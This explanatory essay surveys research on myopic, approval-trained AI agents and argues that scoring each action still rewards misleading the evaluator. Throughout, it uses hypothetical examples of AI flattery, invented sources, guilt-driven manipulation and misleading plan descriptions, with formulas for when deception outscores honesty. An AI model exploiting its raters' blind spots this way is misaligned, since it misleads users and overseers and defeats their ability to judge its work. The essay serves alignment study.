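# How agents trained only for immediate approval manipulate and deceive their evaluators

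## Agents trained to win approval for each action

In AI safety research, a myopic agent is an AI system that maximizes only the score for its current action and ignores later scores. Myopic agents appeal to researchers because many of the dangers they foresee in advanced AI depend on long-term plans. A system that maximizes reward over years may gain by hiding its faults today or by resisting shutdown. A myopic agent has no such long-term incentive. But a person still has to score each action, and the agent can earn a high score by misleading or pressuring that person.

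### Reinforcement learning from human ratings

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical score called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training shifts the policy toward actions that brought high rewards. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess. A programmer can write the reward for chess in a line of code because the rules determine who won, but nobody knows how to write such a line for "gave good advice".

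Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments in place of a reward written in code. Raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. People are too slow to score every answer that training produces, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each text a single number, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as the probability that the text is the preferred one of a pair. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

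The reward model learns which answers people chose, and people sometimes choose badly. The evaluator is whichever person, reward model or other AI system gives the score, and the agent's training is only as good as the evaluator's judgment.

### Training on the current score alone

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the sum of its present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose an agent can sell a crop now for 5 points, or tend it now for a reward of 3 and sell it at the next step for 10. With γ = 0.9, tending is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 points, so the agent tends the crop. With γ = 0, tending is worth only 3 points, so the agent sells.

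Myopic training sets the discount factor γ to 0. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of this kind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write the rule as π(s) = argmax r(s, a), which means that in situation s, the policy π picks the action a with the highest immediate reward. They note that this is the same as looking only one step ahead.

An agent trained to win approval for each action would be of little use if the score covered only immediate results. A letter to a landlord, for example, has achieved nothing when an assistant finishes drafting it. The evaluator therefore has to predict an action's later consequences and include them in the score, so that it reflects how good the action is overall. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval so that whenever the human prefers one action to another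 in a given situation, the preferred action gets the higher score. Because the score already accounts for long-term consequences, the agent can take the action with the highest expected approval and ignore everything after it. The paper's theorems assume that the user knows the environment well enough for this to yield the best long-run results as well. This is a strong assumption about a person supervising a capable machine, and much of the dispute over approval is about what happens when it is false.

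An agent trained only for immediate approval can still learn to think ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which learn by predicting one word fragment at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. An agent whose evaluator rewards the first step of a sensible ten-step plan will do well if it can work out the other nine. Setting γ = 0 only prevents later scores from reinforcing an earlier action.

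Researchers differ on how long a period counts as immediate. Lambert treats one prompt and one answer as a whole episode. Farquhar and colleagues speak of steps, each ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, and give a single turn of dialogue as a natural example. Other researchers score a conversation as a whole. Here an episode is any stretch of behaviour that receives one score, and a myopic agent maximizes only that score. Episode length therefore affects which behaviour benefits a myopic agent. If the evaluator scores each message separately, the agent gains nothing from a compliment that wins approval only three messages later, but it can gain from that compliment if the evaluator scores the whole conversation once at the end.

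### Christiano's proposal

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent design based on approval. His essay appears as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website for technical explanations. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur has a question-answering system that can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences. For each action, Arthur uses the system to forecast the rating Hugh would give, between 0 and 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

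Christiano argued against the assumption that advanced AI must be goal-directed, meaning that it chooses whatever best brings about some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed player makes the moves that win, whereas Arthur, the approval-directed agent, makes the moves that Hugh, his overseer, would consider good after long thought. Christiano acknowledged that the less capable of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both.

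Christiano argues that Arthur is still useful to Hugh because the Hugh who limits Arthur is a much-improved version of the real one. The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee any number of agents without spending his actual time on them. The hypothetical Hugh can think for far longer than any real decision would justify, with powerful computers, many assistants and even the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate very small choices. In a chess program, for example, he might rate the choices about which lines to explore and let the final move follow from them. If the program makes billions of these choices each second, the resulting system can be much smarter than he is. Finally, Arthur can advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, or can itself oversee a more powerful successor.

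Christiano also claims several safety advantages. One is that judging an action requires less than choosing a goal. Anyone who gives a machine a goal must be able to say which futures are good, and for a very powerful machine that may mean judging the whole future of the universe. In a follow-up essay on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, he illustrates the difference with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To steer an AI toward the right box, the evaluator doesn't need to know where the diamond is, only which box is more likely to hold it given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. The evaluator therefore has to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. That is fairly easy with a simple machine but very hard with one that knows much more than its evaluator, and Christiano treats it as an open question whether people can do it with the help of AI assistants.

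Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to accept correction. If Hugh would approve of Arthur shutting down on request, Arthur shuts down, even if it calculates that it could serve Hugh better by staying on. He expects their failures to be mild, too. A goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal works against its owner and has reason to hide this, whereas if Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur only behaves carelessly, and Hugh soon notices. The exception Christiano allows is that Hugh might approve of actions that hide the mistake. He means deliberate approval, but Hugh is more likely to approve such actions without realizing what they hide, and that case is harder for the proposal to handle.

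Even an honest and attentive Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur drives, since driving is 99% likely to be the best action. These ratings don't reflect that one of the errors is fatal, so Arthur does what earns the rating and not what Hugh would want, even though nobody flatters or deceives anyone. Hugh should instead penalize a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly, or give high ratings for crossing only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

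In one version of the design, Arthur learns from examples. It predicts the rating Hugh might later enter for each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Hugh sometimes does enter a rating, and Arthur then updates its predictions. Christiano compares this with AIXI, a mathematical idealization of an agent that maximizes its total future reward. AIXI would seize control of the reward if it could. Arthur only predicts how Hugh would rate the current action, and Christiano writes that it will "make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

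Christiano qualifies the claim that the agent makes "no effort to manipulate". He notes that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now, and says he would not want to use this version where the stakes are high. He also writes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find those actions and take them. He suggests making Arthur's internal reasoning approval-directed too, so that Arthur searches for Hugh's blind spots only if Hugh would approve of the search. The claim therefore rules out attempts to change Hugh's future ratings for the sake of future scores, but still allows Arthur to choose an action now that Hugh will overrate.

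### Predicted approval and actual ratings

"Approval-directed" refers to two kinds of agent. In Christiano's version, an agent called Arthur predicts how his human overseer, Hugh, would judge an action after careful thought, though Hugh may never make that judgment. The other kind is trained on ratings Hugh actually gives, so its policy shifts toward whatever raises those ratings. Both are myopic, and they would behave alike if the evaluator were perfect.

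An ordinary evaluator's actual rating can differ from a forecast of what he would think after careful checking. Suppose an assistant summarizes a medical report in fluent, confident prose but gets one dosage wrong, and finding the error takes an hour. A forecast of Hugh's opinion after several hours of checking would be unfavorable, but Hugh has forty summaries to rate in a morning, so he misses the error and gives the summary a good rating. Training on his ratings reinforces the confident prose without correcting the dosage error.

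In their formal model, Uesato and colleagues separate the supervisor's true feedback from the feedback the agent observes, which the agent's actions may have altered. Their example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and optimizes the answer. Over time, it may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by nudging them into a habit of giving high ratings, which raises the observed score without improving the service.

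Christiano favours supervised learning on judgments people have actually made, because engineers can build it today, while nobody can run a hypothetical Hugh. In Arbital's follow-up essay, he acknowledges the drawbacks of this change. Systems that pursue a reward signal have an incentive to manipulate it. With approval-based training, this incentive operates only when a human views the proposed action, not when the agent carries it out, but he grants that the agent will then optimize its proposals so that merely viewing them distorts the human's judgment. He adds that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the approach. The change also shortens the long reflection to something like a week of work by people and existing AI systems.

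In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, published on Arbital, Christiano describes an evaluator who rates only a random sample of the agent's decisions, drawn after the agent has acted. As long as the agent cannot predict which decisions will be sampled, it cannot behave well only on those, so it does best by always doing what the evaluator *would* rate highly. This deals with an agent that behaves well only when watched, but it does not protect against actions that win high ratings by misleading the evaluator. Such actions score well whenever they are sampled, so the agent has reason to take them every time.

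Training may also fail to produce the kind of agent it targets. Christiano warns in the original essay that if engineers search blindly through possible agents and keep those that earn high approval in tests, the survivors may not seek approval in general, just as evolution did not make humans reliably maximize their offspring. He later took a more hopeful view of such methods. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers having a human rate a model's answers with the model's help. He notes that approval is a single-step reward and so entirely compatible with a myopic agent, but that the scheme directly rewards the model for fooling the human. Convincing but bad ideas, he adds, might pass for good ones until somebody tries them out.

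Systems in use today are much closer to the machine trained on actual ratings than to Christiano's Arthur. The experimental evidence is mainly about that machine, and it counts against Arthur only to the extent that Hugh would make the same mistakes after long deliberation as he would in a hurry.

### Flattery, deception and manipulation

An agent can raise its rating without doing better work in several ways, and everyday words for them blur together.

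Flattery means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. AI researchers usually discuss it under the broader term sycophancy. For example, a chatbot might call a user's restaurant plan inspired even though the restaurant would have no parking and no lunch customers. Farquhar and colleagues class sycophancy as single-step reward hacking, their term for one undesired action that earns a high reward by itself, and they say that myopic training cannot remove it.

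Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief raises the agent's score. For example, a student asks for a source to support a claim in an essay, the assistant invents a journal article, and the student believes it exists and clicks the thumbs-up. This is deception if training reinforced invented sources because people who believed in them gave better ratings, even if the assistant has nothing like a human intention to deceive.

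Manipulation is changing someone's judgment or choice by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. For example, suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely and that she always leaves just when they are getting close. She stays another half hour and, feeling guilty, rates the evening five stars. Manipulation can work through guilt or well-timed praise, without any false statements, so an evaluator who checks only the facts will miss it.

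One reply may belong under all of these headings. The man with the restaurant hears what he hoped for, comes to believe something false, and may sign a lease because the reply made him feel good. In each example the payoff arrives within the episode, before any later score could matter, so an agent with γ set to 0, which maximizes only its current score, still gains by influencing the evaluator who gives that score.

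## Why a one-episode score still rewards influencing the evaluator

Suppose a student asks an AI tutor why the moon has phases. The tutor's explanation affects what the student believes about the moon and how clever the student feels, and these determine the rating. Training then makes highly rated explanations more likely. If the tutor wrongly says the Earth's shadow causes the phases, but in a clear and friendly paragraph, the student may give it five stars because the false explanation was easy to follow.

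When a reward model gives the scores, no person's beliefs change during training, because the model's raters were influenced earlier. It now rewards whatever misled them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), called such a model "just a vibe check" because it measures what looks good to people, when the actual objective is to solve the problem correctly.

### True value and error

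Let V(a) be the true value of an output a, meaning the score the evaluator would give if she knew all the relevant facts and nothing had clouded her judgment. Let S(a) be the score she actually gives. The difference between the two is her error, e(a), so

S(a) = V(a) + e(a).

This is true by definition. What matters is how the error changes from one output to another. If an evaluator is generous and adds 0.1 to everything, the best output still gets the highest score. Random slips that have nothing to do with the output also do little harm, because they cancel out over many ratings. But if a compliment or a confident tone raises the error, the agent has two ways to earn a higher score. It can improve the output, or it can get the evaluator to overrate it. It will prefer a worse output a′ to a better output a whenever

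e(a′) − e(a) > V(a) − V(a′),

that is, whenever the worse output gains more in error than it loses in true value.

The discount factor γ does not appear in this condition. With the error written in, an ordinary agent's discounted total is

[V(a₀) + e(a₀)] + γ[V(a₁) + e(a₁)] + γ²[V(a₂) + e(a₂)] + …

Setting γ to 0 deletes everything after the first bracket, but the error e(a₀) is inside that bracket and remains. The agent therefore has as much reason as before to raise today's error, though it no longer has a reason to choose today's output to raise tomorrow's error.

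Selecting the highest-scoring work can favor work that the evaluator overrates, even if her errors average zero. Suppose an agent writes a hundred equally good drafts of a letter, and the evaluator's quirks of taste shift each score up or down by as much as 0.2. The draft with the highest score will be one that she overrates, probably by nearly 0.2. Choosing it raises the agent's score without improving the letter.

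### How likely detection has to be

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A tenant asks an AI assistant whether her landlord may keep her deposit. An honest answer explains that it depends on a clause in the lease that the assistant has not seen. That answer is worth 0.6, and she scores it 0.6. A flawed answer confidently cites a law that does not apply, and it is worth 0.3. She gives it 0.8 if she misses the flaw, an error of +0.5, and 0 if she catches it, an error of −0.3.

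Let p be the chance that she catches the flaw. The flawed answer's expected score is 0.8 × (1 − p), which is higher than the honest answer's 0.6 when p is below 25%. At a 10% chance of detection, the flawed answer scores 0.72 on average, so an agent that switches to it raises its score by a fifth and halves the value of its advice. At a 40% chance, the flawed answer averages only 0.48, and the honest answer scores higher.

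The 25% threshold depends on the scores. If the flawed answer earns u when she misses the flaw and c when she catches it, and the honest answer earns h, deception pays when

p < (u − h) / (u − c).

On a harder question, where the best honest answer earns only 0.4, the threshold rises to 50%. The incentive to deceive is therefore strongest where honest answers score poorly, such as on a question the assistant cannot answer.

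A harsher penalty lowers the threshold. If the tenant gives −1 when she catches a flaw, deception scores higher than honesty only when the chance of detection is below about 11%. If she catches just one flaw in twenty, she needs a penalty of −3.2 to remove deception's advantage. But penalties only help if she can tell flawed answers from honest ones. Suppose she also mistakenly gives this penalty to one honest answer in twenty. Honest answers then average 0.41 and flawed ones 0.60, so deception scores higher again.

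Myopia also removes one ordinary reason for honesty. A lawyer who invents a statute risks losing the client, and that risk may deter her even if she would probably get away with it once. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to lost trust, so the penalty for deception has to come within the episode. This is not an argument for long-term agents, because γ = 0 also stops an agent from building up trust to exploit later.

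### Control incentives in causal diagrams

Researchers can reach a similar conclusion without numbers by drawing a causal influence diagram, a picture of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, one or more utility nodes represent what the agent maximizes, and the rest are other features of the situation. An arrow into the decision node marks something the agent knows when it chooses.

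*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used these diagrams to identify which features of a situation an agent might have an incentive to observe or control. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that the earlier definition included events the agent could not bring about, and so overstated the agent's incentives. For instance, a recommendation system might do better if its users had started out with different opinions, but it cannot change those initial opinions.

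*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, which an agent can have only over a feature its decision can affect. To test for one in the tutor's case, suppose the explanation on the page stays the same, but the student has the belief she would have formed after reading a different explanation. If this changes the expected rating, the tutor has an incentive to control her belief. The full definition requires the expected rating to change in this way under every optimal policy, meaning every policy that achieves the highest possible expected utility.

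Everitt and colleagues prove that a simple rule identifies these incentives in problems with a single decision. A diagram admits a control incentive on a feature exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that feature, to a utility node. An approval-trained agent has such a chain:

output → evaluator's beliefs → score.

The diagram therefore admits an incentive to control the evaluator's beliefs. The computer scientist Stuart Russell hypothesised that an advanced AI would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues describe this as a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour.

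"Admits" here means only that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. The authors acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The incentive also covers honest teaching, since a tutor who explains the moon correctly earns a good rating by changing the student's beliefs. The diagram shows that the evaluator's beliefs affect the agent's score. Whether true or false beliefs earn a higher score depends on the error term and the chance of detection.

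Everitt and colleagues also show how a designer can remove a control incentive. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks may show posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of what the user originally liked, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't increase its reward. They suggest training this model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone, so that its predictions exclude the effects of posts the user has since read.

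The equivalent for approval would be a fixed model of the evaluator's judgment, formed before the agent could affect it. The agent then gains nothing by making the real evaluator feel guilty or flattered during a conversation, because those feelings don't change the score. But the model can still overrate some answers. If it was trained on ratings from people who liked confident prose, it will reward confident prose, and the agent gains from that error without changing anybody's mind.

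### What a myopic agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues apply the same rule to MONA, where the reward for each step combines the environment's immediate reward with the overseer's approval.

Their Theorem 3.1 compares a MONA agent with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. At each step, the MONA agent has a control incentive on the current state and both parts of the current reward, but not on any later state or reward. The ordinary agent has one on every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode.

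The proof traces the arrows from each agent's action to its utility nodes, the rewards it maximizes. For the ordinary agent, every later reward is a utility node, and a chain of arrows runs from the action through the current and later states to those rewards. For the MONA agent, only the current step's two rewards are utility nodes. Its action still affects what happens later, but no arrow leads from those later events to anything it maximizes.

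Approval is one of the rewards the MONA agent still has an incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues write that the agent therefore still has incentives to manipulate the source of approval, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Their diagram has no separate node for the rater's beliefs, but adding one between the current state and the approval reward gives the same result by the same rule. However, the agent no longer has an incentive to prepare the rater for later steps. Suppose a MONA agent advises a shop owner and receives a score for each recommendation. It has an incentive to make today's plan look safer than it is, but none to win her trust today so that she will approve a bad plan next week.

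If praise raises today's score, training reinforces praise, and a month of it may make the owner more trusting and more generous in her ratings, even though the agent gets no credit for this later effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that removing the incentive for multi-step reward hacking does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it, because the agent might take the first step of a harmful strategy if that step scores well by itself. They also give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, so a shorter horizon does not always mean a lower long-run reward.

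The authors think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for exploits, and unlikely in practice. That is plausible for a complicated scheme whose early steps have no value by themselves, but less so for flattery, because every step earns a high score and also tends to make the evaluator more lenient.

### Planned and selected manipulation

Neither the equation nor the diagrams require the agent to think about its evaluator, but manipulation can also be planned. In planned manipulation, the agent predicts how the evaluator will react and chooses its output accordingly. For example, an assistant might invent a reference because it expects a busy doctor not to check it. This is possible even with γ = 0, because the agent is reasoning only about the current score.

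In selected manipulation, the agent learns to mislead raters without ever representing them as people it could mislead. For example, an agent writes many medical summaries, and by chance some say "studies clearly show" where others say "some studies suggest". Raters prefer the first wording, so training makes it more common, and eventually the agent uses it even where the evidence is weak.

Common training methods make an output more likely when its score is above average and less likely when it is below. In the tenant example, if the chance of detection is 10% and the assistant gives each of the two answers half the time, flawed answers average 0.72 and honest ones 0.60, for an overall average of 0.66. Training therefore makes the flawed answer more likely and the honest one less likely. The calculation uses only the scores, so the result is the same whether the agent planned to deceive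 or stumbled on the flawed answer.

The difference matters for defences that rely on reading the agent's reasoning. Christiano considered such a defence when discussing how an agent might exploit faults in its reward. His first safeguard is for the overseer to inspect an action before anyone carries it out. He noted that this does not stop attacks that she fails to recognize, or attacks that do damage merely because she looks at them. For those, he mainly hoped that the overseer could be smarter than the agent and see some of its thinking. An attacker normally has an advantage because it can choose one weak spot while the defender has to guard them all, but an overseer who can watch the attacker choose knows which spot to defend.

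One critic objected that the attack might come from the training process rather than the agent. The agent might be thinking about something unrelated to its overseer and happen to trigger a flaw in her evaluation. Training would then reinforce that line of thought because it scored well. The agent would have no plan to deceive her, so she would not find one by reading its thoughts.

A defender of the approach gave several replies:

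- The overseer could study how the model developed. If she found a problem, she could search back through earlier versions to the point where it began, and retrain from just before that point.
- Many attacks depend on something that the agent knows and the overseer does not, and a well-informed overseer would know everything the agent knows.
- The training process is probably much less intelligent than the model it produces, so the most worrying attacks should come from the model.

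The critic still objected that a simple process with enough computing power could eventually find every weakness, and that ruling out one class of attack leaves the others. The defender answered that training changes a model slowly, so an earlier version, with human help, should be able to catch problems as they develop. The critic doubted that future training methods would always work in small steps. The defender conceded that nobody yet knew exactly how the overseer should look for attacks.

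*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which examines how to find situations where a model would behave unacceptably, describes a similar search through earlier versions. According to the paper, the search depends on the model having no way to trick the overseer into believing it is acceptable when it is not. An error that the evaluator cannot see violates this condition. If she does not know that "studies clearly show" misleads her, she will not mark any version as the one where the problem began.

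A model's history can help an evaluator detect manipulation even when no single summary looks suspicious. If a phrase rises from 5% of summaries to 60% over the course of training, and ratings rise with it, she has a reason to check the evidence behind those summaries. Reading an agent's reasoning can only reveal manipulation the agent planned. To find manipulation that training selected without the agent planning it, someone has to compare the outputs with the facts.

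The critic also considered an agent that picks plans to serve a hidden goal while also looking good to the overseer. He expected further training to weaken the hidden goal, because a similar agent that gave it less weight could concentrate on looking good and would score higher. Another participant replied that reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best-scoring agent. But even if the critic is right, the agent ends up with a stronger drive to look good, and he himself expected that optimizing hard for looking good would reliably trigger failures in the overseer's judgment.

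### When the incentive disappears

The agent has no incentive to mislead the evaluator when the best available output gets the highest score. The evaluator can be too strict or too generous, as long as her errors don't favor a worse output by more than it falls short in true value.

A score meets the condition if it depends only on whether the output is correct. For example, when a program checks an agent's answer to a long multiplication against the known product, a persuasive explanation doesn't change the score. But few tasks have an answer key, and even when one exists, the agent may exploit faults in the checking program.

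Where a person has to judge, she must catch each kind of flaw often enough that it scores lower on average than an honest answer. A high average detection rate across all flaws is not enough, because the agent can choose which flaw to use. Suppose the tenant catches 60% of basic legal errors but only 5% of invented court cases. With the scores from the earlier example, a basic error earns 0.32 on average, an honest answer 0.60 and an invented case 0.76, so the agent scores highest by inventing cases.

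Shortening episodes does not remove the incentive to influence the evaluator, because the evaluator still reads and judges an output in every episode. Christiano's Arthur is an agent that chooses the action its overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long reflection. Even for Arthur, the incentive disappears only if that reflection would correct every flaw in Hugh's judgment that Arthur could exploit for a higher rating.

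## Whether judging plans before they are carried out removes the incentive

When an evaluator scores a plan before the agent acts, the actions in the plan cannot yet have deceived her. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent to deal with a damp patch on her wall. The agent can repair the leaking pipe, which takes a week and fills the house with dust, or it can paint over the stain and tell her it has fixed the leak. If she scores the finished job, she gives the repair 0.7 and the paint 0.9, because she sees a clean wall and believes the pipe is sound. If she scores both plans beforehand, knowing what each involves, she still gives the repair 0.7 but gives the paint only 0.1.

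### Judging with the evaluator as she is now

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes agent designs by how they evaluate plans. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximize it, so it gains by hacking the system that supplies the reward. Researchers call this wireheading. An observation-utility agent scores its plans with its current utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. If the agent considers rewriting this function to always return a high number, the change doesn't raise the plan's score, because the agent still scores the plan with the current function.

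Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the agent's task is to satisfy a person. Someone has to define a measure of how much the person likes a plan, and an agent can usually manipulate whatever is measured. Demski presents approval-directed agents, which maximize a human's approval of individual actions, as a way around the hard problem, because the human replaces the utility function as the evaluator. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, restated the idea in terms of plans. In his version, the agent uses the current human, whom it has not yet brainwashed, to judge plans before carrying them out.

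Let E₀ be the evaluator as she is now, and Eₐ the evaluator as action a would leave her. An agent that maximizes the rating it will receive picks the action with the highest R(a, Eₐ), while one that uses her present judgment picks the action with the highest R(a, E₀). Painting over the stain gives her a false belief about the pipe, which changes Eₐ but cannot change E₀.

Demski prefers this kind of redesign to a growing list of prohibitions. He imagines using a classifier that recognizes bridge-building to train a system to build bridges. The system can score well by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Engineers can add that trick to the training examples as a failure, but they cannot list every trick in advance, and the system may keep learning while the classifier stays fixed. Likewise, a rule against painting over stains would leave the homeowner's agent free to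 hang a picture over them. She can reject both tricks using her present judgment, provided she understands what the agent is proposing.

### When the description persuades

Somebody has to describe the plan to the evaluator, and she rates that description. The agent might describe the paint job as "treat the affected area, restore the finish and reassure the client", and every phrase would be true. If she rates that description 0.8, the agent again prefers painting to the repair, even though it has not yet touched the wall.

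One reader of Christiano's proposal imagined an extreme case with a perfect simulation of Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's example. For each action open to Arthur, the agent, a copy of Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show his approval. The reader expected a search through these actions to find a description that brainwashes Hugh into approving. A defender replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options, but conceded that a long enough search will find actions Hugh misjudges even if that process is dumb.

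The danger grows with the range of actions the agent can propose. An agent that chooses among ten buttons has few ways to mislead its evaluator. If an action can be any three-paragraph message, some messages will exploit the evaluator's weaknesses, and a capable agent searching for the highest rating will tend to find them.

One critic therefore thinks agents should not be made to care about ratings at all. The critic compares two children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains by finding things that fool her. The other cares about working hard, so he has no reason to look for flaws in her judgment. Another researcher answered that both children choose plans using some internal estimate of what is good, that either estimate can be wrong, and that an evaluator who also marks down plans she thinks would trick her might do well enough. The same researcher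 asked how anyone would train the second child, since the attempt might produce one who values difficulty and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. Much of this dispute depends on how often the evaluator recognizes a trick, which also determined whether deception was worthwhile in the tenant example.

### Unreadable plans and learned evaluators

Byrnes points out that an advanced AI would form its plans in terms of its own model of the world, which people may be unable to interpret. This is part of the problem of informed oversight, which is how to make sure the overseer knows what the agent knows. There would also be far too many plans for people to review. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, and Byrnes estimates that useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of evaluations.

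Engineers would therefore have to replace the evaluator with a model that predicts her judgments. Demski lists trust in this model as one of two open problems for approval-directed agents. A version of his bridge example shows how such a model could fit all its data and still be wrong. Suppose a system learns a concept from examples of bridge-building that people have labelled. The concept "whatever these people labelled as bridge-building" will always fit at least as well as the intended one. More examples cannot rule it out, because it matches every label by definition.

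A model of the homeowner has the same weakness. "Plans she rated highly" fits her past ratings at least as well as "plans she would rate highly if she understood them", and better wherever she made a mistake. An agent that looks for the plan with the highest predicted rating will tend to pick one that the model overrates. Demski suggests asking people to classify made-up examples for which the two concepts give different answers, including some from imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. But people could judge such examples only if someone explained the AI's learned concepts in terms they understand, and the learned evaluator was needed because that is difficult.

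Demski's other open problem is how approval-directed agents could compete with systems that plan ahead. Christiano had already accepted that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. Byrnes thinks this is especially limiting when the agent's reasoning includes a model of the evaluator that judges each idea as it comes up. His example is an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The present evaluator does not know what this phrase means, so a model of her cannot tell whether the idea is worth pursuing. If the model rejects everything she cannot follow, the agent can do little that she could not have thought of, but if it is more lenient, the agent can use jargon to hide a bad plan.

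A commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated evaluator understands, arguing that any sound new concept must have developed from concepts closer to her own. This would help if she could tell a good explanation from one that only makes her feel she understands.

In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano proposes getting around this limit with a chain of overseers. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee one slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee another, until technology, rather than the overseer, limits how smart the agents can be. Each overseer has to catch the flaws in the next. If each independently had, say, a 2% chance of approving a serious flaw in its successor, a chain of thirty would have about a 45% chance of letting at least one through.

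### Approval for each step of reasoning

The agent has to find a misleading proposal before it can use one. Christiano suggested removing that search in his original essay on Arbital. Arthur makes many internal decisions before it acts, such as which calculation to run next. If it runs a calculation because the result will help it find a highly rated action, it is pursuing a goal within its own reasoning, and it can benefit from Hugh's mistakes. Under Christiano's proposal, Arthur would instead run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it.

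Before the homeowner's agent comes up with "restore the finish", for example, it might consider which wording would keep her from asking about the pipe. She would disapprove of that reasoning, so an agent that reasons only in approved steps does not pursue it and never reaches the misleading description. Christiano expects such an agent not to exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, because actions that rely on those errors do not get "approval for approved reasons".

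This requires Hugh to be coherent, as Christiano assumes he is, so that a series of steps he rates highly produces behavior he would approve of as a whole. People are not always coherent. The homeowner might approve of shortening the description, then of dropping the technical terms, and end up with a proposal that never mentions the pipe.

Arthur also cannot check every step for approval. Christiano's essay notes that checking whether Hugh approves each time a program moves data between registers would never end, because the check itself consists of more such moves. At the lowest level, Arthur follows instructions and simple habits that programmers chose or training reinforced because they tend to produce approved actions. Manipulation selected by training can enter at this level. If training has reinforced the phrase "studies clearly show", the agent may write it out of habit, without forming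 a plan to deceive that Hugh could reject.

Christiano also acknowledged that there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of. He thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether engineers could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it. One reader objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors down a level. A defender of the approach later said internal approval was not really relevant to advanced AI built with methods like today's.

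### Pride and imagined approval

Byrnes rejects the training methods Christiano went on to develop, called iterated distillation and amplification. In these methods, a person works with copies of an AI system to make better judgments than they could alone, engineers train a new system to imitate the results, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes doubts that this would work very well or produce AI powerful enough to matter much. He still thinks the idea of approval-directed agents may be worth saving, and he sees human pride as an example of it.

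Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires an honesty-loving man, also named Hugh. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick would impress the real Hugh later, but the Hugh Alex imagines is appalled as soon as Alex considers it. Byrnes hypothesizes that human brains have an innate "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant for Alex to think of himself as someone Hugh would admire. The plan to deceive Hugh feels bad, so Alex tends to drop it. The imagined Hugh corresponds to E₀, the evaluator before any deception.

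Byrnes takes the example to show that powerful general intelligence is compatible with this kind of motive, because some people already have it. He allows that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other considerations outweigh his pride, and that what matters is what Alex believes Hugh values, whether or not that belief is correct. Byrnes does not claim to know whether the analogy leads to safe AI. In a later essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he still describes finding code that would give an AI good social motives as an unsolved problem.

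A commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was studying how such a motive works, not proposing a plan for AI alignment. He pointed to people who act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This is a good reason to think the motive can be strong, but people who ignore everyone else's opinion are also hard to correct when the idol whose approval they imagine is wrong.

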